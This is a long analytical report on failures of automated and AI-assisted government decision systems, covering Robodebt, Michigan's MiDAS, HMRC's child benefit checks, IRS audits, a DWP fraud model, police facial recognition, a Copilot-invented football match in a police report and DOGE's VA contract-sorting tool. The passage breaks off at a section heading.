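Robodebt relied on simple division, and the Dutch model calculated a risk score; neither was a general-purpose model. The pressure to launch them came from savings targets and the politics of fraud rather than a wish to win an AI race, so the cases can't show that describing AI adoption as a race causes harm.

The inquiries show how a launch goal can outrank legal and technical doubts. Once the Australian budget relied on the savings from Robodebt, officials treated the need for legislation as an obstacle to get around. A promised adoption date could have the same effect if a minister announces it before anyone knows whether the system is lawful and accurate. The Pentagon memo comes close to treating testing and certification as obstacles when it lists them among possible "blockers".

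The Australian case also suggests that more testing alone may not prevent failures when agencies are under pressure. Before Cabinet saw the proposal, Human Services already knew that averaged debts were usually wrong. Officials would probably have ignored the evidence from three more months of testing too. The department lacked someone who had seen the results, had the authority to stop the launch and would not suffer for doing so.

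Adding a human check did not solve the problem. In the 2015 version of Robodebt, staff also raised debts from averaged income. In 2017 the minister added a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, yet roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations still used averaging over the next three financial years. Dutch officials also reviewed claims with high risk scores by hand.

The Royal Commission nevertheless called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Both points can be true, because staff protected claimants before 2015 by doing work such as asking an employer for payslips. An official who only approves the software's average protects them much less.

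The comparison with AI adoption is weaker on incentives. Robodebt could meet its savings target only by finding debts, so the target pushed officials towards harming claimants. An agency can meet an AI adoption target by giving staff a tool that drafts emails. In that respect, pressure to adopt AI is less dangerous than a savings target, though the two can overlap, as they do in Britain.

The faults also differ in how easy they are to find. Anyone who knew the benefits law could see what was wrong with Robodebt's income averaging once they knew how it worked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and such access would probably have exposed the fault quickly. An expert could have spotted nationality in the Dutch model's list of indicators but would have needed error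 rates for different groups to find subtler discrimination. Faults in a general-purpose model are harder still to find, because publishing its instructions would not reveal which doctor's letter it will summarise wrongly.

The commission warned that more complex AI could cause even greater disasters, because agencies can deploy it quickly and widely and its failures are harder to understand. Robodebt supports the warning about scale but offers little evidence about complexity, since officials understood averaging well enough to remove the word from the Cabinet proposal.

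Both inquiries followed known disasters, so they can't show how often an agency's checks fail under pressure. Error rates from other systems, such as Michigan's unemployment fraud software and the British tax authority's child benefit checks, are a better guide to how often automated accusations are wrong.

The US memo on AI use, M-25-21, would probably cover a risk model like the Dutch one but not fixed rules like Robodebt's, so a government with the same safeguards could have launched Robodebt without applying any of them.

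## Error rates in automated fraud and tax checks

The share of automated accusations that are wrong depends heavily on how rare the offence is. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, using software that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. The software would then flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong. It would still classify about 95% of all claims correctly, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure.

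Statisticians call the 1% fraud rate the *base rate*. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag 9,000 guilty people and 4,500 innocent ones, and only a third of its flags would be wrong. A second, independent check of the same quality would also help. Applied only to the flagged claims in the original example, it would leave 810 fraudulent claims and about 248 honest ones flagged.

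Software like this can still be useful if officials treat a flag as a reason to look at the file. Problems arise when a flag alone stops a payment or counts as a finding of fraud.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud.

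In 2016 Michigan re-examined 22,427 of its 53,633 unemployment fraud flags and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That rate applies only to cases the computer system had decided (Associated Press, 2017). The state then reviewed about 28,000 more findings in which people had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

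Findings made with human involvement had a much lower error rate than those made without it, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Almost half of the findings with human involvement were still wrong. If the 47.5% error rate held for all 28,000, the state made more than 34,000 false findings in total, about two thirds of those it reviewed.

The problem had shown up earlier in appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld. That is very close to the later review's result, though partly by luck, because people who appeal are not a random sample of the accused. Many of the accused never appealed, and the auditor also found that the agency had not given people proper notice, so they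 could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

By August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that wrongly accused claimants could seek damages from the agency, and the state later settled the case, a class action.

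### Families who seemed to have left Britain

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose the benefit, but some never tell HMRC, which may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how HMRC tried to find these parents by matching its claimants against the Home Office's travel records. The match flagged anyone who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

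The travel records came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The match also used only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry, by Channel Tunnel train or across the Irish land border appeared never to have returned.

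The Home Office had told HMRC not to rely on the data alone. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the parent still had a job in Britain, which removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 families and then asked them for proof of residence. It judged 61% of them ineligible, but it had also stopped the payments of 1,411 families who were entitled to them. The 61% was a better result than in its other Child Benefit checks, and HMRC estimated that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent.

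HMRC planned to staff the full programme with experienced people from its tax credits work. When they were delayed, it used temporary staff, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process. HMRC staff agreed this move at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. For trips to most European countries, HMRC also sent people an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data had grown to cover five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the programme had begun.

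Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. HMRC says staff, not software, made each suspension, but without the payroll check they probably had little to go on besides the travel record. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that one mother lost her benefit after a five-day trip to New York with her son. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and more than 22,000 in the next seven. Families had a month to reply, so HMRC had little chance to learn from the first group before expanding the checks.

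After complaints from claimants and MPs, HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and brought back a simplified payroll check. That check alone restored 5,327 payments. HMRC also apologised and offered compensation, but by April 2026 it had paid a total of only £3,200 to 51 people. It could not tell the auditors the average time families had waited to get their payments back.

Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave MPs the results up to 27 July 2026. About 14,400 of the suspended claimants were entitled to the benefit and 9,300 were not, so roughly 61% of the suspensions were wrong. In Northern Ireland, where many people fly from or return through the Irish Republic, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were entitled.

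The figures moved a great deal along the way:

| End of month | Cases closed | Share found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 23,700 | 39% |

At Christmas, the apparent error rate for HMRC's child benefit suspensions was 92%, which was too high because HMRC closed eligible families' cases first. Those families answered HMRC, and the payroll check cleared many of them. HMRC closed most of the other cases in January and February. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that in January HMRC deemed about 5,600 people to have left the country after they did not reply to letters or calls.

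Many of them had probably left. But if a mother moved from Leeds to Bradford and never saw the letter, her suspension would count as correct. There are also errors in the other direction, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The 61% could therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

The dropped check of payroll records would have protected payments to more than 5,000 families, fewer than four in ten of those wrongly suspended. It would not have helped most of the rest, some of whom were self-employed or had no job. They lost money because HMRC stopped the payments before asking any questions, as it had in the pilot.

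When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave families at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It also restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys to the data it matched, and at first opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. The rest were entitled to the benefit, and those who replied kept receiving payments while HMRC checked.

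HMRC wanted to save money rather than compete in AI, and matching the records required no AI. Even so, the case supports the third and fourth steps of the claim better than most. HMRC lacked trained staff but went ahead, dropped a check it had already used, and harmed people the check would have protected. It is still under some pressure to meet the savings target. The 2024 Budget included about £350 million in expected savings from the programme, and Marks now expects less. To limit the shortfall, HMRC proposes to look further back in the travel records, with new safeguards for people whose absence came before their claim.

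### Which taxpayers the IRS audited

Re-examining cases one at a time cannot reveal that an agency checks one group more often than another. Elzayn and colleagues looked for such a pattern at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023). The IRS does not record race, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. They found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at a much higher rate than others. The gap came mainly from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers.

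The choice of target was enough to produce this result without race as an input to the selection model. For example, one tax return might have an 80% chance of containing a wrongly claimed credit of $1,000, and another a 30% chance of containing $20,000 in unreported business tax. An agency that wants to find errors as often as possible would audit the first, while one that wants to recover the most money would audit the second, which is worth $6,000 on average compared with $800. Elzayn and colleagues found that selecting audits by total underreported tax would not have produced the higher audit rate for Black taxpayers, whereas concentrating on wrongly claimed credits tended to increase it.

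*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a related study of income, found that the audit rate for the 2014 tax year jumped to about 1.2% among people with very low incomes. Without the audit projects devoted to eligibility for the credit, it would have been about 0.7%.

In 2023 the IRS acknowledged the racial disparity and said it would substantially reduce its postal audits of people claiming such credits. An individual audit may have correctly found that a low-paid worker owed money. The fault was in the overall selection of people to audit, and an auditor checking individual files for mistakes would have missed it.

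### The British welfare department tests itself

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published the kind of analysis that HMRC and Michigan lacked. The DWP's model scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which help new claimants pay their bills before their first regular payment. Staff review requests the model rates as high-risk and decide whether to pay. They also review a random sample of other requests without knowing which the model chose, so the score is less likely to sway them.

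The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups of people by how often the model referred them in 2024–25 and how often staff then refused their requests. The comparison group has a value of 1.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that staff refused a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
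| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is plainly bad, since the model referred them far more often and was right less often. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be right as those of UK nationals, but an honest non-UK applicant still faces more than twice the risk of a wrong referral because the model refers non-UK nationals more often. For example, suppose that half of the referrals in each group are right, and that the model refers 100 of every 10,000 UK nationals and 227 of every 10,000 others. It then wrongly refers 50 UK nationals and about 114 others.

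The DWP said it had minimal concerns about discrimination but would retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, released under freedom of information law, that found similar disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its enquiry without further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the IMA accepted, based on classified material, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Even without nationality as an input, a model can still refer one nationality more often if other details of a claim correlate with nationality.

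The DWP's analysis does not give the share of referrals that are wrong. It reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection at finding fraud. The imaginary software at the start of this section is about 15 times as effective, yet 85% of its flags are wrong. More than 17% of all requests would have to be fraudulent for even half of the DWP model's referrals to be right. The department estimates that fraud and error made up at most £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances, or 7.5%. Most referrals were therefore probably honest requests, though this is a rough guide because the estimate measures money paid rather than the number of requests.

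However, a wrong referral does much less harm here than in Michigan. The median delay was one day for people whom the model flagged and staff then approved. The benefits are also modest. The department's top official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

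The next model could affect people who already depend on their payments. On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the DWP was testing AI to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes these reviews as checks on whether a claimant is paid too much or too little, or has committed fraud.

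On 9 October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the results differed between groups. In its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. This statement is compatible with the test if a review does not count as a fraud investigation, but the reply gave the MP no information about the advances model, for which the department had already published comparisons.

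### What each method would miss

| Method | Where investigators used it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examining flagged cases | Michigan, HMRC | Fraud that the system never flagged; innocent people who don't reply |
| Appeals data | Michigan | People who never learn of the accusation or give up |
| Outside statistical audit | IRS | Mistakes in individual cases; errors in the estimates of race |
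| Internal fairness tests | DWP | Groups with no data; mistakes by the staff whose decisions count as the truth |

The DWP could test the model for differences in treatment on only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, age, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the department's questions about themselves. It could not say whether the model treats Black and white applicants differently. An outside team could estimate race from names and addresses, as Elzayn and colleagues did, if the department shared its data.

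The agencies could have found most of these faults before a full launch. Michigan could have run MiDAS on a few hundred old cases that staff had already decided, and an error rate near 93% would have been obvious within days. The IRS audits some taxpayers at random for research, and Elzayn and colleagues used those audits to compare ways of choosing whom to audit. The IRS could have made the same comparison before it settled on a target.

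HMRC already had much of the evidence from its pilot, in which 39% of the families whose payments it suspended were entitled to the money. But it judged the pilot mainly by the fraud it found. If Northern Ireland's share of the pilot was the same as its share of the later programme, about 127 of the families with suspended payments lived there. A simple breakdown by region would probably have exposed the problem with the land border.

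Other errors came from changes that HMRC made after the pilot, so analysing the pilot could not have measured them. To catch them, HMRC would have had to test the changed process on a small group and wait for the replies. Because people had a month to reply, this would have delayed the full programme, which the government expected to run for five years, by perhaps two months.

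## Police use of facial recognition, crime prediction and general-purpose models

Facial recognition has a measurable error rate because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Police now also get written summaries and analyses from general-purpose models, and the error rate of these often can't be measured because nobody can say which ones are right.

### How a match threshold works

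A facial recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. In a *retrospective* search, police compare a picture of a suspect, such as a still from a shop camera, with a database of stored photos. In *live* facial recognition, the system compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Either way, the system reports a possible match only if the similarity score is above a *threshold*, which the operator can change.

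Suppose a police force searches for 1,000 suspects, of whom 400 are in its database. At a strict threshold, the system finds 340 of the 400 and suggests an innocent person for 12 of the other 600. At a looser threshold, it finds 380 but suggests an innocent person for 108 of the 600. The looser threshold therefore adds 40 correct leads and 96 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile if detectives treat each lead as a tip to investigate, but terrible if they make arrests based on it.

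Wrong matches also become more likely as the database grows. If photos of two strangers have a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above the threshold, a search of 20 million photos will return a wrong match about 2% of the time, and a search of 200 million will do so about 18% of the time.

### What the British tests found

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the tool that police use to search the Police National Database. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that when the person wasn't in the database, the tool still returned a match (a false positive) in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people.

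Those figures come from a loose match threshold, and a stricter one reduces the gap. Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a stricter threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The leaders reversed the order a month after giving it. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the forces had a legitimate reason to object. But the leaders restored a setting they knew to be biased, and the pressure to do so came from detectives who wanted leads rather than from an AI race.

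The data protection regulator heard about the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

Slow adoption also played a part. Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the database ran a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the vendor had since updated several times. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it told Eastern Eye has "no statistically significant bias" (*Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*). That means any differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance at the settings tested.

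Police inspectors were still reporting problems in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays their finding that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted. Others uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. A laboratory test at a fixed setting with decent photos can't detect these mistakes. The Home Office had promised new legislation and an independent watchdog a week earlier, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

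Defenders of the technology also have good evidence. Policing Insight cites NPL data in which the system returns the correct identity in 99% of cases, whereas people comparing two photos side by side have made errors in about a third of cases on standard tests. The 99% measures how often the system finds someone who is in the database, while the false positive rate concerns people who aren't, so the figure is compatible with the bias findings. The human error rates are a reason to use the software, but also to worry about the officer who checks its output. A search of millions of faces picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, so the officer gets an unusually hard pair of photos to compare.

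NPL applies the same two measures to live systems, as in its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. A live system can produce few false matches and still be of little use. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces on London's railways. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, yet London is expanding its use of the technology.

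The gaps between demographic groups also appear outside Britain. In the US government's tests of one-to-one matching, they have persisted even though the best-performing products have changed, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

### Detroit and South Wales

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search on a poor-quality still from the shop's camera had returned his old driving licence photo. Detectives put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he did not commit.

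The line-up was not an independent check on the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and anyone who had seen the video was likely to pick him for the same reason.

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the city paid $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one, without independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's limits and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. These rules restrict what officers may do with a match but don't change the software or its match threshold.

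In Britain, South Wales Police twice used live facial recognition in Cardiff when Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was nearby. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, that its data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had never satisfied itself that the software wasn't biased by race or sex.

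The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it ruled that the force had breached its equality duty by not finding out whether it was. The vendor kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this was understandable but held that it did not relieve the force of its duty. Having an officer look at every match before anyone acted on it was not enough to meet that duty either.

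South Wales Police had been using live facial recognition since 2017, but proper testing came later. In August 2021, a year after the judgment, the Home Office funded a project under which the National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but at looser settings the system wrongly matched black people more often.

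### Predictions that rarely came true

It is also possible to check the accuracy of crime prediction software by comparing its predictions with reported crimes. In 2023 the news site The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a small area and a time. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime.

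A low hit rate doesn't prove that the software was worthless, because serious crime is rare in any one small area on any one shift, and unreported crimes could not count as hits. A useful test would have compared the predictions with a simple map of past crimes, which costs almost nothing. But Plainfield's police had paid for the predictions and, according to one of their captains, hardly used them.

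Los Angeles, a prominent early customer, dropped the software in 2020, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, took on some of its engineers and patents, so the approach has continued without the original product. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will offend, but the ban does not cover predictions about places.

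### Face matching on American streets

US immigration agents use a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone, and the app compares the image with government records. These photos are likely to be worse than posed passport photos, and a wrong result could lead agents to detain a citizen or legal resident.

No official error rate for the app appears to be public. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported court testimony that the app had returned two wrong names for a woman whom agents had detained in Oregon. This single case shows that the app can return a name when it should return none, but not how often that happens.

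Immigration and Customs Enforcement put this app into use before finishing the impact assessment required by M-25-21. When FedScoop reported on the missed April 2026 deadline, the Department of Homeland Security was more than 50 days into a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of Brookings told the site that the shutdown did not excuse missing a deadline everyone knew about. The department has since filled in most of its safeguard fields, but even completed fields wouldn't include how often agents get a wrong name or what threshold they use.

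### The match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council considered whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police recommended keeping them out, and the group agreed on 16 October. When it met again on 24 October, the police gave it a written report that cited a November 2023 match against West Ham as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but that match never took place.

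Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. The error had actually come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and he wrote to correct himself six days later.

The invented match can't have caused the ban, since it appeared in a report written eight days later. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that Copilot was also the source of some of the key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. A letter the police sent to the group's chair on 10 October, before the ban, included some information from an AI search. The committee does not identify exactly which claims Copilot produced.

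*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026), lists eight inaccuracies in the force's report and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The report put 5,000 police officers on duty in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river, whereas the Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi fan. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. If he is right, Copilot supplied a false detail to people who were already inclined to believe it and so had little reason to check it.

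Almost no one checked the material, some of which bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". Checking a fixture list would have shown within minutes that the match was invented. The advisory group also did not challenge the police evidence firmly, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

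Sky Sports' *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that Guildford stepped down under mounting pressure. In August 2026 the IOPC, the watchdog for police conduct, announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The inspectorate published its final report in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report tells chief constables to apply robust quality checks to any intelligence product made with AI. The force has banned the use of AI for similar intelligence work.

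Nobody seems to have ordered staff to use Copilot. The committee saw evidence that the use was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to the chief constable. The case therefore fits the explanation of a race to adopt AI less well than the idea that individuals take up AI faster than their employers can write rules for it.

National policy now pushes police towards AI. A Home Office factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites the prime minister's intention to "maximise the potential" of AI in the public sector, and reports over £50 million in direct grants to policing for specific projects since the 2024 election. Tight budgets add to the pressure. *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI* (Bisknell, 2026) reports that the county's policing boss said the cash-strapped force had no choice but to use AI. In October a senior Derbyshire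 detective came under investigation for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and nothing except the county connects the case to the policing boss's statement.

### Why a general model is harder to check

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that such failures have a common cause. They begin with narrow tools, which are built for a single task. To train a face matcher, developers must decide what counts as a correct match, collect examples with known answers and measure how far the software's answers are from the known ones. This gives developers an error rate whether or not they care about safety. The work is also slow and expensive, which keeps the number of tools small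 enough for outsiders to examine.

A general-purpose model removes the need for that work. Its developers trained it on vast amounts of text without any particular police task in mind. An officer who wants it to summarise witness statements only has to write an instruction, without defining what makes a good summary. Relins and Birks draw four consequences from this.

Accuracy no longer has a fixed standard. A summary can mislead by leaving out an important fact, even if every sentence in it is true.

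With general-purpose models, bias appears in wording rather than in error rates. A model might describe one suspect as "aggressive" and another, who behaved in the same way, as "distressed". Counting wrong matches can't reveal this, and reading thousands of documents carefully may be impractical.

A general-purpose model will readily give fluent reasons for any answer, but these are hard to trust because experiments have found that they often leave out what actually produced the answer.

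Accountability weakens when police software gives officers finished analyses instead of match scores. An officer who receives a match score can add information the software lacks, such as where the suspect was that night. To confirm a finished analysis, however, the officer has to read the underlying files, which is the work the model was supposed to save, so the force saves more time when its officers check less.

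Relins and Birks conclude that safety work used to be part of building a tool but has become optional. They want police to pause operational use of general-purpose models until better evidence exists. They also doubt that forces can contain the risk by using these models only for low-stakes work. Summarizing an incident report becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on the summary to decide whether a child is in danger.

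### A general model with one fixed job

A police force can give a general-purpose model a single task and measure its accuracy as it would for any other tool. For example, to test how well a model identifies robbery reports that mention a knife, staff can read 500 old reports, record the right answers, and run the model on the same reports. If the model makes 10 mistakes, its error rate on this sample is 2%, and its true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%. With enough reports, the force can also compare error rates across districts or groups of victims. It can repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

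Relins and Birks reply that a system built on a general-purpose model remains a general-purpose system, however narrow its task appears. As evidence that measurement is inadequate, they cite a 2025 study in which code written by such models passed automatic tests but was often unfit for use. But those tests were only a proxy for code quality, whereas in the robbery example, whether the report mentions a knife is exactly what the force wants to know. Relins and Birks also describe evaluation methods for specific police tasks as "a concrete and achievable standard", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that accuracy cannot be quantified.

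Testers can measure some open-ended work too, though less completely. They could list the five facts a detective most needs from each of 200 case files and count how often the model's summaries omit one. To look for bias, they could change only the suspect's name in a report and compare the model's summaries of the two versions. Page references would let an officer check a summary's statements without rereading the whole file, but they would not show what the summary had left out.

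The argument is stronger as a claim about incentives. A force can test a general-purpose model on a fixed task, but it doesn't have to test the model before using it. The task also seldom stays fixed, because an officer who uses the assistant for robbery reports can also ask it about football fixtures. A good score on robbery reports would not have predicted the error about the West Ham match.

Relins and Birks's account of narrow tools is somewhat too favourable, although they acknowledge that such tools have a poor record in criminal justice. South Wales Police did not test its software for bias, and British forces returned to a threshold they knew was biased. Journalists, not the police, calculated Plainfield's hit rate. Outsiders could still count the narrow tools' errors afterwards, but they needed records of what the software had produced, whereas West Midlands Police at first could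 not tell MPs correctly whether it had used AI at all.

In *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), the College of Policing announced a Copilot Centre of Excellence, due to open in autumn 2026. Police forces will use it to share good practice and prompts (written instructions to the model). A shared prompt is close to a fixed task, so one team could test it for every force that uses it unchanged.

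## Failures of generative AI in government offices since 2025

General-purpose models have also failed in government offices outside policing. The reasons are usually hard to establish because agencies rarely publish the instructions their staff gave the model. One exception is a tool that the VA used in March 2025. Its author put the code online.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, started work for DOGE at the VA on 17 March. ProPublica reported that he finished the first version of a tool for sorting the VA's contracts on his second day. The tool used a language model twice on each contract, first to extract details such as the total value and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", meaning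 that the VA could cancel it.

The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Newer OpenAI models could already process more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older one the VA already had under contract. The model put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were in a public database.

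Lavingia instructed the model to spare "direct patient care" but did not specify what a hospital needs to provide it or which contracts federal law requires. The model flagged contracts for internet service at VA offices and for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. It had failed to extract any details from the lift contract, and the reason listed for flagging it was a lack of evidence of a clinical purpose. An instruction to pass such cases to a person would have avoided this error.

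ProPublica found that every clarification added to the instructions because of a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have added corrections for contracts the model had flagged wrongly, so the revisions could only make the tool flag more contracts.

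The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments. This overlap does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations, since officials might have chosen some of the same contracts without it. The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and it called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia said that staff had corrected the invented values and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. But VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, some had only 255 characters to defend a contract. Two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reports.

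Lavingia partly blamed a lack of time, saying that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. But at 20 minutes per contract, about 125 people working eight hours a day could have done it in 30 days, and the VA had nearly 500,000 employees. More than half of the 30 days had already passed when he started. The deadline made a crude tool attractive, but officials could still have assigned more people to the first sort.

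DOGE also used ChatGPT to look for grants linked to diversity programmes, and cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and cooling system, according to court documents cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### Recruits sent on the wrong course

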